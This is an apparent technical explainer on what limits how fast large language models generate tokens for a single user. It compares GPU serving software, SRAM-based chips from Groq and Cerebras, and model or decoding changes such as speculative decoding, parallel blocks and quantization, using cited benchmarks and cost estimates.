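Better software can increase speed and lower cost together. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that, with more than a hundred sessions running, the company's tuned software served DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to each user twice as fast as vLLM did on B200s. It also reports that peak output tripled. doubleAI sells the software, but gains of this size are plausible given how much time conventional software loses between kernels.

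### Prices of fast services

Xiaomi charged three times its normal price for the fast version of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which it described as about ten times as fast. This was a two-week promotion in June, and customers had to apply for access, so the price may not have covered the cost.

Suppose such a service uses eight GPUs, each rented for $3 an hour, to serve one request at a time. At 1,000 tokens per second, it generates 3.6 million tokens an hour for $24, or about $6.70 per million. At the 680 tokens per second estimated for agent tasks, the cost is about $9.80 per million, and it doubles if the GPUs are idle half the time. These rough estimates leave out the GPUs that process the prompts.

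Anthropic's fast mode costs twice as much for up to 2.5 times the speed. That price may not reflect the cost of speed on GPUs, because the company uses several kinds of chips, but it is consistent with the part of the cost curve where extra speed adds little cost. If weights take up an eighth of the memory, running 2.5 times faster would raise the cost per token by about 27%, before counting fixed delays.

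Operators can limit the cost of a fast service by using it only for the part of the work that benefits. In the system SemiAnalysis describes, ordinary vLLM servers process all the prompts and send the KV caches of urgent requests to TileRT servers and those of other requests to ordinary ones. The operator can also reassign GPUs between the two services as demand changes. A company that buys separate chips for fast answers, such as those from Cerebras or Groq, has to decide in advance how much of the fast service it will sell.

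The TileRT service is less expensive than its batch size suggests. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, TileRT gave one user 340 tokens per second and processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, apparently including prompt tokens. A GB300 system with conventional software served 12 requests at 154 tokens per second each and processed 240 tokens per second per GPU. TileRT was therefore more than twice as fast for each user, but used about 1.5 times as much GPU time per token. SemiAnalysis estimates that at the same cost per output token, TileRT can be up to twice as fast as conventional software.

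### Does cost or latency set the speed?

For most users, cost limits speed long before latency does. A provider that serves a model at 35 or 50 tokens per second could make each answer several times faster on the same GPUs by serving fewer people. It doesn't, because most customers wouldn't pay for the lost output. Agents may change this. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions, which benefit most from speed, now make up most of the traffic.

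At the top of the range, latency becomes the main limit on speed. TileRT already runs a single request on eight GPUs, so the operator can't shorten the pass by removing other users. Renting a whole rack would take nine times as many GPUs and, by the estimate above, raise GLM-5 from 494 to at most about 690 tokens per second.

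## Do chips that hold the model in on-chip memory escape the limit?

Some chips keep the weights in SRAM, beside the arithmetic units, and read them in almost no time. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 such chips, generates about 3,400 tokens per second for one request with a 31-billion-weight model. But each chip can hold only a small piece of a model, so the weights must be spread over many more chips. Exchanging data between the chips then takes far more time than reading the weights.

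### Fast memory, but very little of it

A bit of SRAM takes up much more silicon than a bit of HBM. The table compares two GPUs with three SRAM designs. The figures for Groq's first chip come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), those for Groq 3 from NVIDIA, and the wafer's bandwidth from Converge Digest:

| Chip | Memory for weights | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it |
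|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms |
| Groq, first generation | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 2.9 µs |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 3.3 µs |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (a whole wafer) | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 2.1 µs |

The SRAM chips can read everything they hold in about the time GPUs need for a single small all-reduce.

A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each fits on one H100. Groq's first chip holds 230 megabytes, so the same model needs

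$$\frac{70\ \text{GB}}{0.23\ \text{GB}}\approx 304\ \text{chips}$$

for the weights alone. In practice, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Groq's system for Llama 70B has about 576 chips in nine racks. Together they hold 132 gigabytes, which leaves some room for KV caches.

### A schedule instead of barriers

*SHIP*, a paper by Bitar, Vayalapra and colleagues for MLSys 2026, describes the system behind Groq's public cloud service. Groq was an American start-up, and most of its engineers now work at NVIDIA.

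GPUs spend much of each exchange checking whether the data has arrived. Groq's chips avoid this because every instruction takes a known number of clock cycles. The chips have no caches, which would make some reads faster than others, and SRAM doesn't need the refreshing that interrupts DRAM. The compiler, which turns the model into instructions, can therefore calculate in advance the exact cycle in which each result will be ready and when it will reach another chip. The receiving chip uses the data at the scheduled time without checking a flag or waiting at a barrier. The chips' clocks drift apart slightly, so the compiler also schedules small corrections.

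The chips are linked directly, without switches, and pass on messages for each other. Each server has eight chips, all connected to one another, and has links to the four servers before it and the four after it. In a group of 72 chips, a message needs at most three hops of 0.3 microseconds each. Collecting a sum on one chip and sending it back out would therefore take up to 1.8 microseconds, plus the time to transfer the data. GPUs in a GB200 rack need about 2.4 microseconds for a similar number of chips. The advantage is bigger within one server, where the same two steps take 0.6 microseconds.

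Groq's first chip can send only 235 gigabytes per second, compared with 1,800 for a B200. Bitar and colleagues still found that all-reduces of small lists ran faster on these chips than on eight B200s. The B200s were running NCCL, and Groq's lead would be smaller against the fastest GPU software.

The fixed schedule also makes it easier for a chip to send some results while it computes the rest, an overlap that rarely helps GPUs when batches are small. A Groq chip can send the first numbers as soon as they are ready, since the compiler has already reserved the link. In one example with eight chips, the transfers overlapped with nearly the whole multiplication. The chips still had some data to send afterwards, because their arithmetic units produce results faster than the links can carry them.

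Language models don't fit a fixed schedule perfectly, because texts vary in length and a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts while it runs. The compiler therefore plans for fixed sizes and masks the parts a request doesn't use, which wastes some computation.

### Pipelines of tensor-parallel groups

Groq combines the two ways of splitting a model. Each small group of neighbouring chips splits one or a few layers by tensor parallelism, and the groups form a pipeline. This works better than either method alone, for example with the 70-billion-weight model.

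With a pure pipeline of 304 chips, only one chip would work on a token at a time. Reading 70 gigabytes at 80 terabytes per second takes 0.88 milliseconds, so the model could produce at most 1,140 tokens per second. Groups of 16 chips cut the reading time to about 0.05 milliseconds, and no message within a group needs more than three hops. Splitting every layer over all 304 chips could save at most another 0.05 milliseconds. But the chips would fill 38 servers, and a message from one end to the other would need at least ten hops, which take 3 microseconds. The 160 exchanges per token would therefore add at least 0.48 milliseconds.

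Bitar and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on a pipeline of Groq chips with 95 stages of 16 chips each, roughly one stage per layer. The pipeline could handle 380 requests at once. Each user got tokens much faster than from eight B200 GPUs running SGLang, and the speed varied less with traffic. However, the 1,520 Groq chips need about 590 kilowatts, compared with 14 for the eight GPUs, based on the power that Bitar and colleagues list for each chip and its share of the server.

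They give speeds only relative to each system's own peak, so absolute figures must come from other sources. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that Groq's system runs Llama 70B at about 300 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of an H100, but this compares hundreds of Groq chips with a single GPU. Erdil noted that in 2024 Groq was generally only two to three times as fast as the best provider using groups of NVIDIA GPUs.

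At 300 tokens per second, each token takes 3.3 milliseconds. If about seven of the 576 chips share each layer, reading the weights takes 0.12 milliseconds of that, or 4%. Bitar and colleagues acknowledge that the first chip had too little link bandwidth and too few ports, which left the arithmetic units waiting for data from other chips.

### NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX

NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 for a reported $20 billion and hired Groq's founder. On 24 August 2026, it announced full production of the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator dedicated to inference, with the cloud company Nebius as the first customer (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*).

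Each Groq 3 chip can exchange 2.5 terabytes per second with other chips, about ten times as much as the first generation. But Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* gives a chip-to-chip delay of 350 nanoseconds, slightly more than the old system's 300.

The testing company Artificial Analysis ran Google's Gemma 4 31B, a dense model, on one of these systems. NVIDIA reports a median of 3,382 output tokens per second with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and 3,431 with a prompt of 100,000. Prompt length made practically no difference because the chips can read even a large KV cache very quickly. If a 33-gigabyte cache were divided evenly among all 256 chips, they would take less than a microsecond to read it.

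The next-fastest system, from Cerebras, reached 882 tokens per second according to Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026), or 870 according to Tom's Hardware. The Groq system's fourfold lead probably overstates the difference between the machines. Artificial Analysis tested the Groq system through a private connection, sending one request at a time, while the other providers were serving ordinary customers on shared systems. The figure also counts only output, so it excludes the time a user would wait for the system to read the 100,000-token prompt.

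The test probably used speculative decoding, though NVIDIA doesn't say. In NVIDIA's own test with coding questions, the same model reached a median of 4,767 tokens per second and exceeded 5,500 on a fifth of the tasks. A machine with a fixed schedule should take about the same time for every pass, whatever the text. Code is easier to predict than most text, so speculative decoding would explain why the model ran faster on coding questions. Part of the difference could also come from how tokens are counted, since Artificial Analysis converts every model's output to a standard token.

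NVIDIA showed an even higher speed on stage for the same model, 10,996 tokens per second, which its presenter called "self-reported". ServeTheHome describes this as the speed at which one rack can decode, so it is unclear whether a single user would get all of it.

For larger models, NVIDIA intends the LPX to work alongside a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. There are three ways to divide the work:

- The GPUs read the prompt and send the KV cache to the Groq chips, which then generate the whole answer.
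- The GPUs keep the cache and compute attention, while the Groq chips run the feed-forward steps.
- The Groq chips run a small model that guesses tokens, and the GPUs check the guesses with the large model.

The second method solves the problem of where to put the cache, but it brings back a slow exchange between racks, because the token's state has to travel between them for every layer that attends to the full text. If this took 2.8 microseconds each way, the fastest time DeepSeek measured between servers, the trips would take 0.34 milliseconds per token in a model with 60 such layers. That alone would limit the model to about 3,000 tokens per second.

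According to a summary on daily.dev, NVIDIA says GPUs combined with Groq chips produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 NVL72 when each user gets 400 tokens per second. Like NVIDIA's comparison of Vera Rubin with the GB300, this one is made at a speed where the older system can serve very few users, so the gain would be much smaller at 50 tokens per second.

### Cerebras and the whole wafer

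The American company Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 small cores, each with 48 kilobytes of SRAM and links to its neighbours. As long as a model fits on the wafer, partial results never have to leave it.

Data still takes time to cross the wafer. The cores form a grid of roughly 950 by 950, so if a number takes a nanosecond to move from one core to the next, it needs nearly a microsecond to cross the grid. Giving each layer its own region shortens the trip. With 32 layers on one wafer, each region is about 170 cores wide, and a number moving at that speed can cross it in less than 0.2 microseconds.

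The wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so a model with 70 billion weights needs two wafers at one byte per weight or four at two bytes. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that Cerebras puts different layers on different wafers, as in a pipeline. Each token moves between wafers only a few times, whereas splitting each layer across the wafers would require two transfers per layer. On the company's previous system, the CS-3, each transfer took about 5 microseconds. Four transfers add about 20 microseconds per token, compared with about 800 if each of the model's 80 layers were split.

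The CS-4, which Cerebras introduced in August 2026, holds three wafers and cuts this delay to 2 microseconds, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. The wafer's basic design is unchanged. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, attribute the doubled speed per user to more power and a higher clock frequency, at about the same cost.

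Extrapolating from internal tests, Cerebras says the CS-4 can generate more than 1,000 tokens per second with models of over 10 trillion weights. That speed would require the shorter delay between wafers. At one byte per weight, 10 trillion weights fill 227 wafers. At 5 microseconds per move from one wafer to the next, passing through all of them takes 1.1 milliseconds, more than the 1 millisecond available per token. At 2 microseconds it takes 0.45 milliseconds, leaving 0.55 for everything else. Such a system would need 76 racks. 凤凰网's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026) puts the power of one rack at 125 to 135 kilowatts, so the system would draw about 10 megawatts.

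The best-known model on Cerebras hardware is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026, OpenAI began offering it to selected customers in an Ultrafast mode that generates up to 750 tokens per second. The Next Web describes this as roughly 14 times the normal speed, which would therefore be about 54 tokens per second.

Whole tasks speed up less than decoding does. When Cerebras ran GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks, Ultrafast finished them 5.6 times as fast as the ordinary service. Some of the time probably went to reading prompts and running tools, which faster decoding doesn't shorten.

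### Why so much bandwidth gives a much smaller lead

Converge Digest reports that Cerebras claims a wafer has 7,000 times the memory bandwidth of a GPU. In the company's demonstrations, however, the wafer was at most 15 times as fast, generating 2,000 to 3,000 tokens per second compared with 50 to 200 for GPUs.

Part of the 7,000 is simply size. Willison (2024), in *Cerebras Inference*, notes that the wafer is 57 times as large as an H100. For the same area of silicon, its bandwidth is about 110 times as high. The main reason, though, is that reading the weights was only part of the delay to begin with. The next table compares the reading time, at one byte per weight and with all the memory working at once, with the actual time per token:

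| System | Model | Reading | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s with TileRT | GLM-5 | 660 µs | 2,020 µs |
| Groq, first generation, 576 chips | Llama 70B | 1.5 µs | 3,300 µs |
| Groq 3 LPX, 256 chips | Gemma 4 31B | 0.8 µs | 290 µs |
| Cerebras in 2024, one wafer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 µs | 560 µs |
| Cerebras CS-4, three wafers | gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 µs | 230 µs |

The reading times for the SRAM systems are too low because, in a pipeline, only the chips holding the current layer are reading for a given token. Even if the true time for Llama 3.1 8B is 30 times as long, reading takes only 12 of the 560 microseconds.

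According to the first row of the table, GLM-5 would run only about 1.5 times as fast on the eight GPUs even if reading from memory took no time. The SRAM systems can go much further only because their fixed delays are also shorter. The LIMINAL study found the same pattern in its modelled SRAM chips, which were much faster only when exchanges between chips were fast.

This also means that doubling the SRAM bandwidth alone would hardly speed up any of these systems. The CS-4 did become twice as fast when its bandwidth doubled, but the higher clock frequency that raised the bandwidth also sped up the arithmetic and the links on the wafer.

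### Speed still falls with model size

Three pairs of results show how much slower larger models run on SRAM systems. The first Groq figure and the results for WaferLLM, a research program for an older Cerebras wafer, come from *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024):

| System | Smaller model | Larger model | Increase in layers | Increase in time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, first generation | Gemma 7B: 814 tokens/s | Llama 70B: 300 | 2.9× | 2.7× |
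| WaferLLM | Llama 3 8B: 2,700 | Llama 2 13B: 2,039 | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Cerebras service, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B: 1,800 | Llama 3.1 70B: 450 | 2.5× | 4.0× |

In the first two rows, the time per token grew about as much as the number of layers, as one would expect if fixed delays in each layer take up most of the time. The Cerebras service slowed down more. Changing wafers can't be the reason, since 20 microseconds is only 1% of the 2.2 milliseconds that Llama 70B took per token.

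The evidence for a large lead is therefore strongest for small models. Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens per second on the CS-4 for gpt-oss-120b, a small model with 36 layers. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* notes that this is the company's own figure and that it depends on the model and the length of the text.

For the largest models, it isn't clear that SRAM systems are faster. Xiaomi ran a trillion-weight model on eight GPUs at more than 1,000 tokens per second when the model was writing code, which is faster than GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras. The two results are hard to compare, because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and Xiaomi's speed depended on very successful guessing. SemiAnalysis argued that SRAM machines can reach speeds that chips with HBM cannot. That still seems right for small models, but Xiaomi's result makes it doubtful as a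 general rule. Nobody has published an independent test of the same very large model on both kinds of hardware.

NVIDIA's record doesn't show whether these chips escape the limit either, because Gemma 4 31B fits in one LPX rack. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need 2,000 Groq 3 chips, or eight racks, while four Rubin GPUs could hold it.

### The cost of capacity and long texts

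An SRAM system has to be large even if it serves only one user, so it uses energy efficiently only when many users share it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that Groq's first system uses 1 to 3 joules per token. At the power per chip that Bitar and colleagues list, 576 chips draw 223 kilowatts. To use only 3 joules per token, they must produce about 74,000 tokens per second in total, enough for roughly 250 users at 300 tokens per second each. With a single user at that speed, each token would take about 750 joules.

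A pipeline can keep that many requests going at once, but each needs a KV cache, and SRAM runs out of room for them. With Gemma 4 31B stored at one byte per weight, an LPX rack has 97 gigabytes free. If the model's cache were as large as that of Qwen-2.5 72B, the rack would have room for only two requests of 100,000 tokens. Making the pipeline longer gives limited help, because each chip holds fewer weights but keeping all the stages busy takes more requests, each with its own cache.

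Bitar and colleagues found that among Groq's early customers, 92% of requests to a reasoning model and 97% of those to another model used fewer than about 8,000 tokens. In their tests, the system's total output fell as texts got longer. Agent sessions often run to 100,000 tokens or more, so this hardware suits them much less well.

Ordinary memory (DRAM) can store caches between an agent's turns. A typical Groq system for gpt-oss-120b has about 70 gigabytes of SRAM left after loading the weights, but its servers also have 72 terabytes of DRAM. When a conversation resumes, the system can copy the old cache back into SRAM instead of recomputing it. The system can't run at full speed while reading the cache directly from DRAM, because the DRAM delivers only 18 terabytes per second across the whole system, compared with more than 10,000 for the SRAM.

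Cerebras faces the same shortage. It can't simply add more SRAM because cores and memory already fill the entire wafer, so more SRAM would leave less room for cores (Kampman, 2026, *Hot Chips 2026*). Cerebras therefore plans to stack DRAM on top of the wafer in the CS-6, two generations from now. In the meantime, it lets customers use AMD GPUs to process prompts.

Prices at least roughly reflect these costs. *Nvidia's $20bn Groq gamble pays off with low-latency AI chip integration* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NVIDIA expected providers to charge $45 per million tokens on systems with Groq chips, compared with $15 at OpenAI. This was the seller's forecast, and it is better evidence of what customers might pay for speed than of what a token costs to produce.

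### Weights built into the circuit

A chip designer can go further and build the weights into the wiring, so that the chip doesn't have to read them from memory. The start-up Taalas announced such a chip in February 2026. Taalas says the chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, with some loss of quality because the weights are heavily compressed. That is 59 microseconds per token, or less than 2 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. It is roughly nine times as fast as Cerebras ran the same model in 2024.

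The whole model fits on one chip, so there are no exchanges between chips. A model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips of this capacity. If the chips formed a pipeline and each transfer between them took a microsecond, the transfers would add only about 0.12 milliseconds per token, which is less than exchanges add in most GPU systems. The bigger drawback is that the chip can run only the model it was made for. A company that replaces its model every few months would have to manufacture new chips each time and wait for them before offering the new model at this speed.

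## Can the model or the decoding method be changed so that chips synchronise less often?

Both can be changed. The most useful change is speculative decoding, which can halve the time per token without altering the model's output. Other changes redesign the model, which usually lowers its quality somewhat. Davies and colleagues concluded that systems need new algorithms of this kind to go beyond 10,000 tokens per second.

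The time that chips spend on exchanges for each token is

$$\text{layers}\times\text{exchanges per layer}\times\text{passes per token}\times\text{time per exchange}$$

With the simple split, Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, two exchanges per layer and one pass per token, so it needs 160 exchanges per token. Better links and communication software shorten each exchange. The number of layers, exchanges per layer and passes per token depend on the model and on how it generates text.

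### Running attention and feed-forward side by side

In an ordinary layer, the feed-forward step F works on the result of the attention step A. Google's PaLM models run both steps on the same input x:

$$\text{output}=x+A(x)+F(x)$$

Each chip can add its partial results from the two steps before sending anything, so one all-reduce per layer replaces two. Pope and colleagues list two smaller benefits: the chips can combine the matrices of both steps into larger ones, which they multiply more efficiently, and each layer needs one normalisation instead of two. Erdil counts two exchanges per layer instead of four when the matrices are split along both dimensions. By the simple formula, this raises the top speed of Llama 3 70B on H100s from 234 to about 360 tokens per second.

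The measured gain is smaller. *Ladder-Residual* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) ran a 70-billion-weight model on eight H100s, one request at a time. Parallel blocks made the model 22% faster, while removing every exchange between chips, as a test, made it 43% faster.

Early evidence suggested that parallel blocks did little harm to a model's quality. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that they raised throughput by 15% in an earlier project, and that the model learned about equally well early in training. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 1.2 and 3.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and found that parallel blocks lowered average scores on six tests by about one percentage point.

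### Computing without waiting for the exchange

Zhang and colleagues' Ladder Residual design keeps all the exchanges but lets the chips compute during them. Each step uses the token's state from one step earlier, so it can start before the latest results arrive. The chips add those results to the state once they arrive, and later steps use them. This works because a single step usually changes the state only slightly.

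| Design | Speed of 70B model | Average score, 1.2B | Average score, 3.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 60.0 | 64.1 |
| Parallel blocks | +22% | 58.8 | 63.0 |
| Ladder Residual | +31% | 58.9 | 62.9 |
| No exchanges | +43% | – | – |

Developers can make up for the lost quality with a bigger model. Ladder models with about 30% more weights scored slightly higher than the standard ones and still ran 27 to 28% faster. The bigger models need more memory and more computation for training.

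Zhang and colleagues also converted an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, by changing the upper 16 of its 32 layers. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 85% to 11%, then rose to 87% after retraining on 3 billion tokens. The converted model ran 21% faster than the original on eight GPUs. The retraining data probably improved the model independently of the layer changes, so a fairer comparison of scores would give the original the same training. Changing 20 layers instead of 16 left the score at 76% even after retraining.

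Delayed tensor parallelism, from the company Kog, takes a similar approach. Each chip uses its own partial result immediately and adds the other chips' results one or more steps later, so the chips work with slightly different versions of the token's state. De Reynal (2026), in *Affinity-Aware Sharding for Delayed Tensor Parallelism*, points out that it matters which weights share a chip, because a feed-forward step initially receives only the attention results from its own chip.

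De Reynal simulated this on a 600-million-weight Qwen3 model split four ways. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 12.8 before the conversion. After the conversion and a short retraining on 16 million tokens, it was 19.2 with the usual division of weights and 17.0 when the most interdependent weights were grouped together. Converting a finished model this way evidently either takes much more retraining or leaves a clear loss of quality.

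### Leaving exchanges out

Other designs have fewer exchanges. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Track Transformers*, describe a model from Apple that consists of eight narrow models, called tracks, each on its own GPU. The tracks run independently for several layers and then combine their results. The researchers trained versions with 30 billion weights and tested them on eight H100s with one request at a time. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems:

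| Tracks combine | Exchanges per token | Time per token | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 96 | 6.63 ms | 63.0% | 52.3% |
| Every 2 layers | 24 | 6.31 ms | 64.6% | 54.8% |
| Every 4 layers | 12 | 6.08 ms | 60.2% | 53.8% |
| Every 8 layers | 6 | 5.91 ms | 61.5% | 48.8% |

Removing 94% of the exchanges shortened the time per token by only 11%, or by 4% with vLLM, a different serving program. Reading the weights takes about 2.2 milliseconds at two bytes per weight, so most of the time goes to overhead inside the chips, which this design does not remove. Some of the saving may have another cause, since removing the last 18 exchanges saved more time than removing the first 72.

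Combining the chips' results every two layers did not reduce quality in this test. Smaller models lose more quality when the chips combine results less often. In a model with 6 billion weights, combining results every eight layers cut the MMLU score from 56% to 36%.

*SPD* (Kim, Hoang and colleagues) skips the exchange between chips after attention, but only in selected layers of an existing model. *TPHC* (2026) changes the architecture so that the chips no longer have to sum their partial outputs.

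*Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (Lamprecht, Karnieli and colleagues, 2025) keeps every exchange but sends only half the numbers in each. Models with 1 and 7 billion weights lost no significant quality. With 32 requests, the first token arrived up to 14% sooner. A single stream would gain almost nothing, because its exchanges carry little data.

### Fewer, wider layers

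A model with half as many layers needs half as many exchanges between chips. Each layer has to be about 1.4 times as wide to keep the same number of weights. Erdil's formula then gives a 37% shorter time per token for a large model. If each exchange takes the same time regardless of the number of chips, the total exchange time halves.

Kog's Laneformer uses delayed exchanges and has only 15 layers for its 2.3 billion weights. Kog reports 3,000 tokens per second for one request on eight AMD MI300X GPUs and 2,100 on eight H200s, at two bytes per weight and without speculative decoding. The H200 result works out at 32 microseconds per layer. Llama 3.1 8B takes about 38 microseconds per layer on H200s with SiFAR's faster exchanges, so most of Laneformer's lead over that model comes from having fewer than half as many layers.

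Laneformer solves 45% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval+, but answers only 48% of the school science questions in ARC-Easy. The standard 1.2-billion-weight model that Zhang and colleagues trained on far less text scored 70% on ARC-Easy. Kog trained Laneformer mainly for code, so it's unclear how much of its low science score comes from its design.

In 2020, OpenAI researchers made a more direct comparison. They reported that a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the prediction loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. By their scaling law, a model with about a third fewer weights would also have a 3% higher loss. If the result held for large models, using fewer, wider layers would be the better way to gain speed for that increase in loss. By Erdil's formula, cutting the layers to an eighth at equal size makes a model about four times as fast, while a conventional model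 with a third fewer weights is only about 20% faster.

However, average loss may hide weaknesses in particular skills. Meta researchers found in 2024 that among models with fewer than a billion weights, deep and narrow ones did better on tests than wide and shallow ones. A shallow model also runs fewer sequential steps before producing each token, which could make it worse at hard problems.

### Speculative decoding

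Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes per token. The large model can check several tokens in one pass because they already exist, like those of a prompt. In Erdil's description, each round works as follows:

1. A small draft model guesses a few tokens, one after another. The software records the probability q that the draft model gave each guess.
2. The large model processes all the guesses in one pass, which gives its own probability p for each of them.
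3. The software goes through the guesses in order. It accepts a guess if p is at least as large as q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q).

The resulting text has the same probabilities as text written by the large model alone. Suppose the next word can only be "cat" or "dog". The large model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The draft model proposes "cat" 80% of the time, and the software accepts it in three quarters of those cases, so "cat" appears 60% of the time. The draft model proposes "dog" the other 20% of the time, and the software always accepts it. When the software rejects "cat", which happens 20% of the time, it replaces it with "dog", the only word to which the draft model gave too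 low a probability. In total, "dog" appears 40% of the time, the same as with the large model.

The same works for any number of possible tokens. The software accepts a given token as a guess with probability min(p, q) and draws it as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q), and

$$\min(p,q)+\max(0,\,p-q)=p$$

A poor draft model therefore makes the system slower but doesn't make the text worse.

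### Tokens per pass

Suppose the software accepts each guess with probability α, independently of the others, and the draft model makes γ guesses per round. Each round yields at least one token, because a rejected guess gets a replacement. It yields a second token if the first guess is right, a third if the first two are right, and so on. If all the guesses are right, the large model's pass also gives probabilities for the token after them, so the software can draw an extra token without another pass. The expected number of tokens per pass is then

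$$1+\alpha+\dots+\alpha^{\gamma}=\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

Erdil's formula has γ in the exponent instead of γ + 1. It counts the replacement for a rejected guess but not the extra token produced when every guess is accepted, so its result is lower by α^γ. With four guesses and 80% acceptance, it gives 2.95 tokens per pass instead of 3.36.

How much faster the system becomes also depends on the time for drafting. In Erdil's simple model, a pass takes about 4.3 milliseconds for Llama 3 70B and 1.0 for Llama 3 8B as the draft model. At 80% acceptance, that gives:

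| Guesses | Tokens per pass, with extra token | Erdil's count | Speedup, drafting one at a time | Speedup, drafting all in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 2 | 2.44 | 1.80 | 1.6× | 2.0× |
| 4 | 3.36 | 2.95 | 1.7× | 2.7× |
| 8 | 4.33 | 4.16 | 1.5× | 3.5× |
| 16 | 4.89 | 4.86 | 1.0× | 3.9× |

The gains flatten because a guess counts only if all the earlier ones were right. The sixteenth guess is accepted in less than 3% of rounds, and even unlimited guesses would yield only five tokens per pass on average. Each extra guess takes time to draft and makes checking slower, especially in a mixture-of-experts model.

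In Erdil's fuller model of the trade-off between speed and cost, speculative decoding speeds up Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens per second at almost the same cost per token. That is a 38% gain, although Erdil's text gives 66%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the speed doubles from 35 to 71 tokens per second, because the same draft model takes less time relative to the larger model.

### Acceptance rates and built-in drafting

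Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models. The rate depends on the text and on how similar the two models are.

Many newer models come with a draft module that the developer trains together with the main model, a method called multi-token prediction. The module starts from the main model's internal state, so it can be small and still predict well. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-V3's module predicts one additional token correctly 80 to 90% of the time and makes generation 1.8 times as fast. The formula gives 1.8 to 1.9 tokens per pass at those rates, so drafting and checking take little extra time.

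With eight guesses per pass, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro averages 6.3 tokens for code and 4.29 for agent tasks. These averages correspond to constant acceptance rates of roughly 91 to 95% for code and 80 to 86% for agent tasks. The lower figure in each range applies if Xiaomi's count includes the replacement or extra token. A few percentage points matter a great deal here, because with unlimited guesses the average would approach 5 tokens per pass at 80% acceptance and 20 at 95%.

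### Writing a whole block at once

Diffusion language models start with a block of blank or random tokens and revise the whole block in every pass until it is finished, instead of writing from left to right. If a block of 64 tokens takes 16 passes, the model needs a quarter of a pass per token. For a model as wide as Llama 3 70B, each exchange then carries about a megabyte instead of 16 kilobytes. In the flash-comm tests on eight B300s, an all-reduce of that size took about twice as long as a very small one, so the chips would still spend only about half as much time on exchanges per token as they would with a model that writes one token per pass.

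In May 2025, Google reported that its experimental Gemini Diffusion model generated 1,479 tokens per second. The model roughly matched Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on several coding tests, but scored 40% to Flash-Lite's 57% on a test of difficult science questions. Mercury, a family of coding models from the start-up Inception, passed 1,000 tokens per second on H100s the same year. Newer models may do better than these.

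A model that picks several tokens in the same pass can't base any of them on the others. If a sentence could end equally well in "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model that picks both words at once may write "New Angeles". It can correct such errors in further passes, but these make it slower. Speculative decoding avoids this trade-off because the large model checks each guess given the ones before it.

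### Fewer bytes per weight

Storing each weight in half as many bytes leaves the number of exchanges unchanged and halves the time for reading. In Erdil's simple formula, the fastest setup then also uses fewer chips, which shortens the exchanges:

| Llama 3 70B on H100s | Best number of GPUs | Reading | Exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
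| 8 bits | 16 | 1.3 ms | 2.0 ms | 308 |
| 4 bits | 10 | 1.0 ms | 1.4 ms | 409 |

Each halving of the number of bytes cuts the time per token by about a quarter here, and by about a fifth for larger models, where the time depends on the cube root of the number of bytes. The fuller model, with setups chosen to balance speed and cost, gives 83, 99 and 122 tokens per second, so each halving cuts the time per token by 16 to 19%. The cost falls much more, from $0.70 to $0.37 and then $0.23 per million tokens, because the AI model needs 13, 7 and 4 GPUs. Erdil adds that speed can rise more when the smaller model fits on a single GPU or server and the larger one doesn't.

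TileRT's results with GLM-5 point to a similar gain. SemiAnalysis calculates that eight B200s could read four-bit weights fast enough for 3,047 tokens per second. But reading eight-bit weights takes only 0.66 of the 2.02 milliseconds per token. If TileRT produces one token per pass, halving the reading time with four-bit weights would raise the speed by about a fifth, from 494 to about 590 tokens per second.

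### Which gains multiply?

The time per token is roughly

$$\frac{\text{reading}+\text{exchanges}+\text{overhead inside the chips}+\text{drafting}}{\text{tokens per pass}}$$

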